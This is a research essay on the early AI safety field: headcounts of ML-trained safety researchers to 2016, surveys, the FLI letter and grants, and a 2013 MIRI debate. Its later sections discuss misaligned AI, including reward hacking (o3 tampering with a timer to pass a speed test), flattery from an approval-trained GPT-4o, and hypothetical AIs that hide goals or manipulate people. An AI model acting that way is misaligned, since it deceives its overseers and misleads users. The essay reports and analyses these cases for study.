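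ML Anthology's publication list, *Leike, Jan*, shows that Leike was already publishing at ML conferences in 2016, including one paper with Taylor and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI. After finishing his thesis that year, he spent six months at FHI and then joined DeepMind, so he must have started there near the end of 2016. The rule for Hutter's students moves him from the broad group to the strict group on the day he started at DeepMind. The middle total includes him in the strict group, on the assumption that he had started by 31 December, and the low total leaves him in the broad group.

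Krakovna also joined DeepMind late in 2016, after a doctorate in statistics at Harvard. She had co-founded FLI two years earlier, so she was concerned about AI safety before she had a job in ML. Her degree alone qualifies her for the broad group, and her job at DeepMind probably qualifies her for the strict one.

If Legg and Orseau each spent half their time on safety, these four people add up to three full-time equivalents. This agrees with Farquhar's estimate of three to four, and with his remark that most of them had only just joined. The match does not prove the list is complete, because Legg and Orseau may have spent much less than half their time on safety.

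### Google Brain and OpenAI

"Concrete Problems" had six authors, and all the names from Google Brain and OpenAI, except Abbeel, come from its title page. Schulman had just finished a doctorate on RL at Berkeley and was one of OpenAI's founders. His ML training is not in doubt, but the paper is the only clear sign before 2017 that he worked on safety, so he is only a probable member. The case for Mané is weaker still. He was an engineer at Google Brain, known mainly for software that displays what a network is doing as it trains, and whether that counts as ML research is a matter of judgment.

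Christiano worked for OpenAI part time in 2016 while finishing his doctorate. Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, describes him as a recent graduate of Berkeley's theory group, which confirms that his training was in theory rather than ML. In 2017 he published deep RL experiments with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. Some of that work must have begun in 2016, so he belongs to the strict group in the high total.

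### Berkeley and Stanford

Russell is the senior figure in the count. In 2014 he co-wrote a newspaper article with the physicist Stephen Hawking and two others, warning that people were not taking the risks of advanced AI seriously enough. The 2009 edition of his textbook, written with Peter Norvig, had already mentioned the end of the human race as one possible result of success in AI. That passage is part of a survey of ethical questions and is weak evidence that he was concerned, so the middle total includes him from 2014 and the high total from 2011.

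Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Abbeel enter the count because they wrote a 2016 paper with Russell on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Hadfield-Menell was the first author and centred his doctorate on the subject, so he counts as a full-time safety researcher. Dragan worked on robots that interact with people, and Abbeel on robots that learn from demonstrations. The paper fitted their existing research, so either could have joined it without worrying about catastrophe. AI Watch lists both under CHAI, which supports including them, but it doesn't give the dates they joined.

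Eight of the 14 people in the strict middle total wrote either this paper or "Concrete Problems", so the total is sensitive to who co-wrote them. If Russell had written his paper with only Hadfield-Menell, and "Concrete Problems" had been written without Schulman, the count would have been three lower even if everyone had held the same beliefs.

Critch has held posts at Berkeley, but at the end of 2016 his main job was at MIRI. His doctorate was in mathematics, on the geometry of statistical models, so he belongs in the broad group.

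Liang, Steinhardt's supervisor at Stanford, was an established ML researcher. He held an FLI grant for work on predicting when a learning system will fail. His membership is doubtful because many ML researchers would want to do that work for ordinary engineering reasons, and a student's concern about safety does not count as evidence of his supervisor's. Stuhlmüller worked on probabilistic programming, in which a program describes how data might have come about and the computer reasons backwards from the data to the causes. He and Evans used it to infer people's preferences from their imperfect choices. He is a probable member, and only in the broad sense.

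### Oxford, MIRI, Montreal and Canberra

Evans did the same kind of work at FHI, where AI safety was his main job. He clearly belongs in the broad group. One could argue that he belongs in the strict group too, since inferring preferences from behaviour is close to Russell's research, but Evans's methods came mainly from probabilistic programming and cognitive science.

MIRI assigned three people to ML problems in 2016. They were probably Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch, though AI Watch also lists Yudkowsky under that agenda. Taylor had studied ML and probabilistic programming at Stanford and has the strongest case of anyone on MIRI's staff for being counted as an ML researcher. LaVictoire was a mathematician who had worked at the search company Quixey, and he belongs in the count only if that job involved ML research. MIRI therefore had at most three ML-trained researchers even in the broad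 sense, and perhaps none in the strict sense.

David Scott Krueger was clearly trained in machine learning. He did his graduate studies with Yoshua Bengio, one of the leading figures in deep learning, Roland Memisevic and Aaron Courville, according to his page at Mila, the Montreal AI institute. His public concern about AI risk is harder to establish, because his 2015 message on the subject went only to colleagues. He is included in the middle total because he wrote a workshop paper with Leike and Evans in late 2016. Kramár also studied deep learning in Montreal, and he counts as concerned because he volunteered for FLI.

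Everitt was writing a doctorate with Hutter in Canberra, and in 2016 he published papers on agents that modify themselves or tamper with their rewards. Hutter co-wrote some of them, which makes him a probable member. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) shows that both men later took a wide interest in the subject, but it was published too late to count towards a total for 2016.

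### Totals for 2011, 2013 and 2016

Each cell gives the low, middle and high totals. The broad rows include everyone in the strict rows.

| | End of 2011 | End of 2013 | End of 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, strict | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 3 / 4 |
| Full-time, broad | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 8 |
| Part-time, strict | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 14 |
| Part-time, broad | 0 / 0 / 2 | 0 / 1 / 3 | 7 / 13 / 16 |
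| Concern only, strict | 1 / 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 / 3 | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| Concern only, broad | 1 / 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 / 5 | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| **All grades, strict** | **1 / 1 / 3** | **1 / 2 / 4** | **7 / 14 / 19** |
| **All grades, broad** | **1 / 1 / 4** | **1 / 3 / 8** | **14 / 21 / 25** |

Legg is the only definite name in 2011. The high total also includes Russell for his textbook, Omohundro for his 2008 paper and Orseau for his early theory. By 2013 the middle total also includes Steinhardt and Christiano. The high total adds Hutter, who had written about whether machine intelligence could "explode", and Amodei, if his statistical work in biology counts as training.

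Most of the growth came between 2013 and 2016. Roughly half of the 14 people in the strict middle total for 2016 were already doing ML or robotics research at the end of 2013: Legg, Steinhardt, Russell, Abbeel, Dragan, Schulman and Hadfield-Menell. The rest came to ML from other fields or finished their training later. The community therefore gained ML expertise both by attracting people who already had it and by having its own members acquire it. Krakovna and Leike are the clearest examples of members who acquired it.

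At the end of 2016 the 21 people in the broad middle total worked in these places:

| Workplace | Strict | Broad, including strict |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 4 | 4 |
| Berkeley | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 |
| Montreal | 2 | 2 |
| Stanford | 1 | 2 |
| Google Brain | 1 | 1 |
| MIRI | 0 | 2 |
| Canberra | 0 | 2 |
| FHI | 0 | 1 |

Abbeel divided his time between Berkeley and OpenAI and is counted here under Berkeley. More than half of the strict group were at DeepMind or Berkeley. None were at MIRI or FHI, the two oldest organisations in the table that worked only on long-term risks.

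These totals are headcounts, and many of the people counted worked on safety only part-time. If the part-time researchers spent a quarter to half of their working time on it, the strict group amounted to about 5.5 to 8 full-time equivalents at the end of 2016, and the broad group to about 10 to 13.5. Todd remembered about 30 technical researchers in 2017. By that figure, ML researchers in the strict sense did roughly a fifth to a quarter of the field's technical work. Both numbers are rough, and Todd's is a count of people rather than working time.

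### How far borderline names move the total

The strict middle total of 14 falls to 11 without Schulman, Dragan and Abbeel, whose membership rests on one joint paper each. It then falls to 9 if Leike and Krakovna stay in the broad group, and to the low total of 7 if Krueger and Kramár, the two Montreal students, are also dropped. Adding Mané, Liang and Omohundro to the 14 makes 17, and also moving Christiano and Taylor into the strict group makes 19.

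The broad total varies less in proportion to its size, because nobody is excluded for being a theorist. It falls from 21 to 14 without the seven probable members and rises to 25 with the four doubtful ones.

Only six of the 14 had clearly done research on deep networks themselves by the end of 2016: Olah, Amodei, Schulman, Abbeel, Krueger and Kramár. Krakovna might be a seventh, since her doctoral research touched on such networks. Legg ran research at a deep learning company, but his published work was mostly theory. A critic who said in 2016 that hardly anyone in AI safety had trained a deep network was therefore close to right, though it would have been wrong to say that nobody in the field knew ML.

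### Who is probably missing

People who kept their concern to themselves are the hardest to find. Legg told TIME that he used to talk to job applicants at DeepMind about how soon general AI might come and what risks it could pose, partly to see how they reacted, because many people found such talk "completely bonkers". Those who joined had heard the argument, and some probably agreed with it, but the count omits any who neither published on safety nor spoke about it in public. ML researchers elsewhere had a reason to stay quiet if their colleagues were likely to dismiss such concerns.

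Hassabis is also a difficult omission, for a different reason. His doctorate was in neuroscience, but he ran an ML company and took part in its research, so he would meet the strict sense. He had also spoken about the need for care with advanced AI. Counting him as concerned would raise the strict middle total for 2016 to 15. Several well-known professors who signed open letters could also be counted as concerned, depending on what else they said.

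Students are easy to miss because staff pages list them late or never. Daniel Filan wrote a theoretical paper with Leike in 2016, and AI Watch lists him at both CHAI and FHI without start dates. CHAI had just opened, and its first students may have been interested in safety before they published anything about it. Most of these students would count as part-time researchers or as concerned, so they would add more to the headcount than to the hours worked.

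Researchers who worked in other languages are probably missing too. None of the 199 people in AI Watch's table is affiliated with an institution in China, Japan or Korea. Volunteers filled in the database mostly from English websites, so this is little evidence of whether anyone in those countries was worried. Europe is only slightly better covered. Ring, who wrote the 2011 papers with Orseau, had a doctorate in RL and worked in Lugano. If Orseau's early theory counts as safety work, Ring's does too, which would add one person to the high totals for 2011 and 2013.

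The number of people missing from the list is a guess. If the list misses one person for every two it includes, the strict middle total for 2016 would be 21 instead of 14. If it misses one for every person it includes, the total would be 28. Omissions matter even more for 2011, when one missing graduate student would have doubled the total.

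## Interviews, open letters, grants and surveys among machine learning researchers

Before 2017, several people tried to find out what ML researchers outside the AI safety community thought of its concerns. Their results suggest that many would agree the risk was real, but very few thought it was worth their own time.

### Alexander Kruel's interviews, 2011 to 2013

Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, emailed researchers to ask when human-level AI might arrive and whether it might wipe people out. Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, reprints the standard email. In it, Kruel asks for the recipient's opinion "as a noted expert", says he is neither a journalist nor attached to a university, and lists the people he has already interviewed. He seems to have chosen people by reputation rather than by a sampling rule. His respondents included AI researchers and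 the mathematician Timothy Gowers. He revised the questions twice, so not everyone answered the same ones.

Most of the people Kruel wrote to ignored him. In his *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011), he adds that a few others replied but asked him not to publish their answers, and he paraphrases four anonymous replies. One expert considered the people at the Singularity Institute intelligent and well-meaning but naive about how thinking works. Another thought the risk had to be taken seriously, but that AI posed no threat yet and that humanity was much more likely to destroy itself by other means. It is hard to know why the rest didn't reply, since they may have found the questions silly or have been worried about AI but feared for their reputation.

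David Krueger recommended the series to his research group in Montreal in 2015 and mentioned four respondents whose names he recognised: Shane Legg, Michael Littman, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Larry Wasserman, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University. Littman had worked on AI for almost 25 years, mainly on reinforcement learning. He, Legg and Schmidhuber disagreed about nearly everything.

| | Legg | Littman | Schmidhuber |
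|---|---|---|---|
| Years by which human-level AI has a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance | 2018, 2028, 2050 | 2050, 2062, 2112 | No dates given |
| Chance that badly made AI wipes us out | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Practically zero | "Low for the next few months" |
| Chance that human-level AI rapidly makes itself far more intelligent | Unknown; could be very fast or impossible | Practically zero within days, 1 per cent within five years | High in the next few decades |
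| Making AI provably friendly first | Some theory is useful, but most analysis would be shaky | Impossible | Doomed |
| AI compared with other dangers | The greatest risk this century | Far below physics experiments and biological agents | Less predictable |
| Awareness of the risk | Too low | Too high | Most AI researchers think it irrelevant for now |

Legg's range for extinction referred to the period within about a year of human-level AI, and he added that nobody had a good estimate. He thought prolonged suffering was unlikely because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do so efficiently. He thought more money would help, but he saw the main obstacle as cultural, since serious study of the risk would stay on the fringe until researchers expected human-level AI within their own lifetimes. He also worried that once they did, companies and governments might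 panic in secret and start an arms race.

At the end of 2011 Legg restated his forecast on his own blog, as a log-normal distribution with its most likely year at 2025 and its mean at 2028. A log-normal distribution has a long tail on the late side. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the waiting time, the most likely waiting time is $e^{\mu-\sigma^2}$, the median is $e^{\mu}$ and the mean is $e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$. Counting from 2011, the first is 14 years and the last is 17, so

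$$\sigma^2 = \tfrac{2}{3}\ln\frac{17}{14} \approx 0.13.$$

That puts the median at about 2027, consistent with what Legg had told Kruel, but the 90 per cent point at about 2036, much earlier than the 2050 he had given Kruel.

He also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a single system that could see, hear, move and use language at a basic level, and that had mostly learned these abilities rather than been programmed with them. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. It was a single network that could play games, describe pictures and control a robot arm, but it did not process sound.

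Littman's dates deserve less weight than their precision suggests. He later explained that he got 2050 partly as a joke. The best algorithms for a famous logic problem take about $c^n$ steps for $n$ variables, and researchers had been finding algorithms with smaller values of $c$. He had once fitted a line to those values, and it fell below 1 in 2050, when the problem would become easy. His scepticism did not depend on his dates. Even if human-level AI already existed, he gave it only a 1 per cent chance of becoming vastly superhuman within five years, because he thought intelligence grew by experimenting with the world rather than by introspection.

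Michael Littman's opinion of AI risk barely changed. Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*, reports that he dismissed predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us". Few people in the AI safety community predicted that, so the remark does little to answer their arguments. But *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017) records that, after a long discussion of his reasons, he still saw no value in work on long-term risk.

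Schmidhuber, who had co-supervised Legg's thesis, accepted more of the community's premises than Littman did. He had designed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would be useful. He expected that once someone published a practical version, many users would give it goals that conflicted with those of humans, and the survivors would decide in hindsight which values were good. Yet he did not argue for reducing the risk, so he falls outside the AI safety community as defined here, although a count based on forecasts alone would include him.

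### The open letter of January 2015

FLI reached far more ML researchers than Kruel did. Galef (2015) announced its open letter on 11 January 2015 in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. That day, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge reported in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed the text as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and the total eventually passed 11,000.

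The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), used "robust and beneficial" to describe AI systems that do what we want them to do. It mentioned the possible end of disease and poverty but not extinction, and referred to dangers only as "potential pitfalls". A longer document attached to the letter was more direct, warning that a system pursuing a task might rationally resist attempts to switch it off or change its purpose, but people could sign the letter without reading the attachment.

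FLI's list of prominent signatories includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the three best-known deep learning researchers of the time. It also includes Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, who co-founded OpenAI later that year, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, Christopher Bishop of Microsoft and all three founders of DeepMind. By a rough reading, at least twenty people on the list had done ML research. Most of them are not in the name-by-name count, and treating their signatures as evidence of concern would more than double that count's strict middle total of 14 for 2016.

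Bengio is the clearest example of a signatory who may not have shared the fears behind the letter. Krueger, who was his student, remembers him saying around this time that people worried because they "read too much science fiction". Bengio also sent the group an article criticising the letter. He may have signed it later, or he may have thought its request sensible but the fears overblown. According to Krueger, Hinton and LeCun also played down the risk in public.

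According to Future of Life Institute (2016), FLI checked the signatures through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by its own staff, with direct contact or a public declaration in some cases. These checks confirm that a person signed, but not what the person was worried about.

The list is also a poor guide to who was involved in safety work. Only six of the 25 people in the name-by-name count appear among the prominent signatories: Legg, Laurent Orseau, Stuart Russell, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Steve Omohundro. Others may have signed but not been prominent enough to be listed there. Most of the people who later did safety research at ML laboratories were still students or junior employees in January 2015.

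### The 2015 grants

Applying for a grant takes more effort than signing a letter, so FLI's grant programme gives a somewhat better measure of interest. Tegmark (2015) reports in *And the winners are…* that reviewers read almost 300 proposals and recommended 37 teams, which were to share about $7 million over three years. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) credits the money to Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy reports that it contributed $1,186,000, which accounts for most of the increase over the roughly $6 million FLI had originally planned to award in this round. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later gave the total as $6.5 million, or about $176,000 per project.

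Judging from general knowledge of the field, eight of the 37 project leaders were clearly ML researchers: Russell, Percy Liang, Thomas Dietterich, Stefano Ermon, Fuxin Li, Benjamin Rubinstein, Adrian Weller and Brian Ziebart. Several others worked in neighbouring fields such as planning or probabilistic programming. The name-by-name count includes only two of the eight, Russell and, as a doubtful case, Liang. If the other six also belonged to the community, the high strict total for 2016 would rise from 19 to 25.

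Most of the grant recipients' projects dealt with problems that ordinary ML systems already had, such as networks that fail without warning. The money gave researchers a reason to apply regardless of their views on superintelligence.

At least seven of the 37 projects did address long-term risk directly:

- AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, compared the brain's computing power with that of supercomputers and looked for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies.
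- MIRI proposed simple models of agents that would not resist correction by their programmers.
- Another team planned software to test ways around the obstacle that Löb's theorem poses for self-modifying agents.
- Christiano wanted a system to act as its human operator would have chosen if the operator had been involved in the decision.
- One group modelled how to divide effort between near-term and long-term safety work.
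- Another used fault trees, diagrams of how separate failures combine, to map the ways people might build superintelligence.
- IDSIA, the Swiss laboratory where Schmidhuber worked, proposed to study how a self-improving system learns to respect constraints as it gains experience.

The IDSIA team, the closest of these to ML, criticised the mathematical approach that MIRI favoured. The team argued that proofs about a machine's behaviour rest on unrealistic assumptions about the world and run into the same obstacle. It preferred a system that makes small, reversible changes to itself and keeps those that experience supports. Other exceptions included Russell's project on giving machines human values. But the work on long-term risk was mostly led by people from outside ML, while ML researchers mostly led the work on making current systems reliable.

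### Krueger's Montreal

Krueger's 2026 memoir describes holding these concerns inside a leading deep learning group. In late 2012 he took Hinton's online course on neural networks and decided that human-level AI was a couple of decades away, not a century. He joined the University of Montreal the next year, expecting to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry about extinction, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or had not thought about it. He found that, with a few alarming exceptions, they had not thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would follow superhuman AI, Krueger said it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

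The main argument came in early 2015, when Bengio sent the group a radio interview in which he played down the risk, along with the article criticising FLI's letter. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. He wanted the field to refocus radically on the risks and thought political change mattered even more, because companies and countries would gain from powerful AI before they suffered from it. The thread grew to 66 replies, with 21 from Krueger, 11 from Bengio and 34 from the rest of the group, so the subject interested people even if few of them shared Krueger's view. Krueger thought the counterarguments were poor. He remembers Bengio pointing out in person that whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent.

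According to Krueger, open mockery had largely given way to polite indifference by 2016. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and a safety workshop at a major ML conference had made the subject respectable. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that this was cool and describe their own work on computer vision. Krueger says Bengio had come to think that it was probably good for a few people to study the problem, though others were more pressing. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from 2023, Bengio says that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade. This is compatible with Krueger's account, since Bengio could easily have been both interested and sceptical.

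Krueger has told parts of this story elsewhere. In *Facing ai extinction* (Krueger, 2023), he says that before 2012 he did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction was a taboo subject for most of his career and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. These accounts agree, but they all come from Krueger, so they cannot confirm his memory.

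He claims to be the second person, after Owain Evans, to enter the field of AI largely because of extinction risk. The claim is wrong if MIRI's mathematics counts as AI research, since Eliezer Yudkowsky and others were doing that work for the same reason years earlier. It is more plausible if "the field of AI" means academic AI and the laboratories that grew out of it.

Legg entered that field long before Krueger, but his forecast for 2028 drew him back to university, and he may have been more excited than worried. Jan Leike, whose interest in AI safety dates from around 2012, came at nearly the same time as Krueger. Nick Hay, a doctoral student in AI at Berkeley who signed the FLI letter, seems to have had ties to the Singularity Institute before he went to Berkeley. He might have preceded both Krueger and Evans, though those ties do not establish why he chose the field.

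Steinhardt is another possible rival. A user called jsteinhardt, presumably the same person, commented on the Schmidhuber interview that XiXiDu (2011) posted that June. The list of comments has no dates and includes one by Krueger, who discovered the series only around 2015, so Steinhardt may also have commented years later.

Krueger was probably among the first five or ten, but his exact place is guesswork. He believed he was first until he learned about Evans. He also corrected the date when Russell began speaking publicly about the risk. In the first part of the memoir he wrote that this was after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and in the next part he moved it back to a panel at an AI conference in 2013. If the panel counts as stated concern, Russell should enter the middle totals a year earlier, which would raise the strict total for 2013 from two to three.

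Krueger's account is good evidence of his own motives, and anyone with the old emails could check the size of the thread. But it is weaker evidence of what other researchers believed. Montreal was one of the most important deep learning groups, but people at Berkeley or DeepMind might have remembered these years differently.

### The 2016 survey

In mid-2016 Grace, Evans and others surveyed ML researchers systematically, publishing the results as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted all 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, the two leading ML conferences, and 352 replied, a response rate of 21 per cent. The sample was much better than Kruel's because it did not depend on the researchers' fame or willingness to be quoted.

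The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. Forty-eight per cent thought society should give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 12 per cent thought it should give less. Unless the people who did not respond held very different views, the typical ML researcher in 2016 did not think the danger absurd.

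The survey also included Russell's argument that a highly capable system will pursue exactly the goal we give it, even when we have left out things we care about. About 70 per cent of respondents agreed that this was at least a moderately important problem, but only 5 per cent placed it among the most important in the field. Sixty-three per cent said that working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems, and about 8 per cent said that it was more valuable.

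Eight per cent of the 352 respondents is 28 people, twice the strict middle total in the name-by-name count. The same share of all 1,634 authors would be about 130. Many more ML researchers may therefore have thought safety work unusually valuable than ever did such work or spoke about it publicly. The true number could be lower, since people interested in the subject had more reason to respond, and a survey answer didn't commit anyone to working on safety. The answers also depended heavily on wording. Respondents gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance within 45 years when asked about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but put the automation of all jobs more than 120 years away.

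The latest survey in the series appears to be *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), conducted in autumn 2023. Among 2,778 researchers, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent, unchanged since 2016. About 70 per cent wanted more priority for safety research, an increase of more than twenty percentage points over the same period. A Business Insider article about a study of 2,700 researchers, probably this one, reported "only a 5% chance" of extinction, but that figure is the median of a wide range of guesses.

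## Recorded debates between machine learning researchers and MIRI, 2013 to 2016

MIRI recorded some of its arguments with outside researchers, so we can check what each side expected before anyone knew how AI would develop. The longest took place on 27 October 2013, when Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI. Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called the meeting because he, Steinhardt and Amodei often told one another that MIRI had a bad strategy.

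MIRI's transcript of the meeting is 62 pages long. MIRI edited and paraphrased it, so it is better evidence of people's reasoning than of their exact words. MIRI also published a summary of the disagreements in January 2014. Steinhardt drafted it, and Yudkowsky supplied his own wording where he thought the draft expressed his views badly.

Steinhardt was the only ML researcher in the room, yet Amodei and Karnofsky usually took his side, so ML training cannot fully explain the disagreements. Its effect is clearest where Steinhardt knew more about ML. When Yudkowsky remarked that neural networks were still around but had lost, Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky had heard of deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network, but thought of them as something different. Steinhardt said they were rebranded neural networks.

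### Proof or statistics

Yudkowsky worried most about an AI that rewrites its own code. Its programmers might watch it behave well ten thousand times, but they would learn only how it behaves in conditions like the ones they tested. He compared this with drawing items at random from a barrel. After 1,000 good draws, he would put the chance that the next one is bad below about 1 in 1,000. (Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, gives $1/(n+2)$ after $n$ good draws, or 1 in 1,002.) But this reasoning does not apply to an AI that has just become far more intelligent, because it can now do things that it could not do during testing.

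Small risks also add up. If each rewrite has an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that the goals survive $n$ rewrites is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If $\varepsilon$, the chance that a rewrite changes the AI's goals, is 1 in 1,000, the goals survive 1,000 rewrites only about 37 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky therefore wanted something close to mathematical proof in the part of the system that approves rewrites. He considered logic a bad fit for describing the world, so the AI would reason about the world with probabilities, and the proofs would be about that reasoning.

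Steinhardt thought a program that blindly repeated whatever had worked before would fail long before it became dangerous, because the world changes all the time and any capable system must already cope with change. He pointed to the brain, which keeps working when it loses a part because no single part makes its decisions. Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, for which engineers test some components, prove things about others and add spare hardware. Steinhardt replied that Mars was an easy case: "Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff." In a messier environment, he expected statistical methods to work better than formal proofs.

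Yudkowsky and Steinhardt disagreed less than the summary suggests. Yudkowsky was happy to use statistical ML inside a safe AI for tasks such as vision. He had few worries about the algorithms of 2013 at the level of power they had then, but he would have worried if someone ran them on a computer the size of the moon. Steinhardt's forecast that logical approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI has held up well, since the most capable systems today are neural networks. Yudkowsky was concerned with whether statistical evidence of safety would still hold for a system much more intelligent than its designers, which nobody has been able to test.

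### Smiling faces

Yudkowsky's main example was an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can produce them only by making people happy, so its programmers see a machine that makes people happy. Once it is powerful enough to manufacture smiling faces directly, it no longer needs to make people happy and covers everything with those faces instead.

Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI". Amodei argued that a system must understand a great deal about people to make them smile, and that it would be odd for programmers to give such a system so crude a goal. Both seem at first to have taken the example to be about a machine that confuses smiles with happiness. Yudkowsky said the machine understood the difference perfectly well, but the programmers had misunderstood the machine because they had never known its goal and had only a record of its good behaviour.

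He then explained why he expected an AI to correct false beliefs but not altered goals. With beliefs, he said, "reality bites back". An AI that believes things fall upwards will make bad predictions, notice, and change its mind or stop working. But if something alters a tenth of its goals, the other nine tenths give it no reason to think anything is wrong.

Amodei's best reply was that the two kinds of failure might occur together. He suggested that most AIs that could end the world might first make some gross mistake about how the world works and so never become a threat. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI must work in order to be safe, but saw no reason why a working AI would have to be safe.

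Steinhardt accepted part of the argument. He agreed that writing a rule by which an AI could find out what it ought to value was a real problem, but he expected companies to work on it because they would want AI to pursue goals too complicated to write down. He described research on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer infers from a person's driving what the driver cares about: smooth road is good, slippery road is worse, and leaving the road is very bad. Yudkowsky had not heard of this as a kind of reinforcement learning. When Steinhardt said he knew of nobody working on the general problem, Yudkowsky predicted that this would still be true in 30 years. Less than three years later, Stuart Russell launched CHAI with this problem near the top of its agenda.

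### Whether human values are natural categories

In the driving research, people had already told the computer which stretches of road were slippery. Yudkowsky said he would be very impressed by a system that came up with the idea of slipperiness on its own. He expected commercial AI to stay well below human levels of abstraction, perhaps until a sudden jump to superintelligence.

He thought that even a superintelligence would have trouble with some human concepts. He called a category natural if it helps with prediction. After seeing three examples, you can guess how the fourth will behave, and if you have drawn the category wrongly, your guesses fail. His example of an unnatural category was "person" as applied to Terri Schiavo, an American woman who spent 15 years severely brain-damaged while her family fought in court over whether to remove her feeding tube. An AI could know every fact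 about her brain and predict everything her body would do without ever deciding whether she was a person.

The three guests disagreed. Steinhardt argued that an AI has to predict what people will do, and people act on concepts such as "person". It would help the AI to know whether someone agreed with it after careful thought, because of an emotional appeal, or because it had interfered with their brain. The AI would have perhaps a thousand such concepts, including one for what the person really wanted, although it might not treat that one as special and nothing would connect it to the AI's actions.

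Yudkowsky thought an AI would actually form the category "things that make humans say yes", which includes every way of fooling them. He mentioned prospect theory, the finding that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. An AI that only wanted to manipulate people would need to know about this bias, but it would have no reason to work out what they would want without it. Amodei said that different things surely went on in the brains of a drug addict and someone living a fulfilled life. Yudkowsky replied that the natural category would also include a person whose brain the AI had altered to make them feel good. Before they left the point, Amodei suggested that fulfilment might be a natural category over a longer period, and that an AI dealing with people for years might need it.

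### How these two disputes look now

Language models have since shown that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about machines learning human concepts. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 can explain why a smiling person may be unhappy, or set out the arguments on each side of the Schiavo case. They learned this largely by predicting human writing. Writers use words like "person" and "fulfilled" constantly, so a model that misunderstands them predicts badly, and training penalizes those errors. Yudkowsky had imagined a machine that studied people only to get round them.

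Models given the right concept have not always acted on it. A small real case of optimising for whatever wins people's approval came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI later explained that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards had weakened the reward that kept flattery in check.

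In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, described a similar failure in OpenAI's o3. METR had asked the model to write a faster version of a program. Instead, o3 wrote code that returned the answer the scoring software had already computed and interfered with the timer. When METR asked whether the user had wanted this, o3 answered no. Developers were still dealing with this kind of behaviour in 2026.

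Yudkowsky can claim he was right that a system can understand what people want and still pursue something else that its training happened to reward. Steinhardt and Amodei were wrong to find this kind of failure implausible. But Steinhardt can fairly point out that he predicted the systems we now see, which have a concept of what people want but nothing that makes them act on it.

In 2013 Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of AI disasters of gradually increasing size, since people could learn from them. The failures of 2025 were much too small to count as disasters, but they gave developers early warning of the problem. OpenAI noticed the flattery within days and reversed the update. These failures don't show whether developers would catch a flawed goal in a system capable of hiding it.

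### Question-answering machines

Karnofsky had earlier suggested that people might build AI as a tool, like Google Maps, that would show a plan and let the user decide whether to follow it. Steinhardt preferred to discuss an "oracle", a system that turns a question into a precise query, looks it up in a large store of knowledge and gives an answer. He and Amodei thought such a system was fairly plausible.

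Yudkowsky thought an oracle without goals was possible but would take about 50 years longer to build than an AI that shared human values. He expected people to reach advanced AI by having earlier AIs design parts of their successors, and he did not see how a system could do design work without having design goals. Steinhardt and Amodei pointed out that programmers already used compilers and proof assistants, which help without having goals.

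They also disagreed about whether people could check such a system's answers. Yudkowsky imagined someone asking it for a protein factory that would cure malaria and getting a design that worked but also contained the beginnings of another AI, labelled something like "malaria cure efficiency enhancer". People might miss this even if the system wasn't hiding it, because the explanation could be too long to follow. Amodei said the users should ask the system to predict what would happen with and without that component, and that they would notice the enormous difference between the two forecasts.

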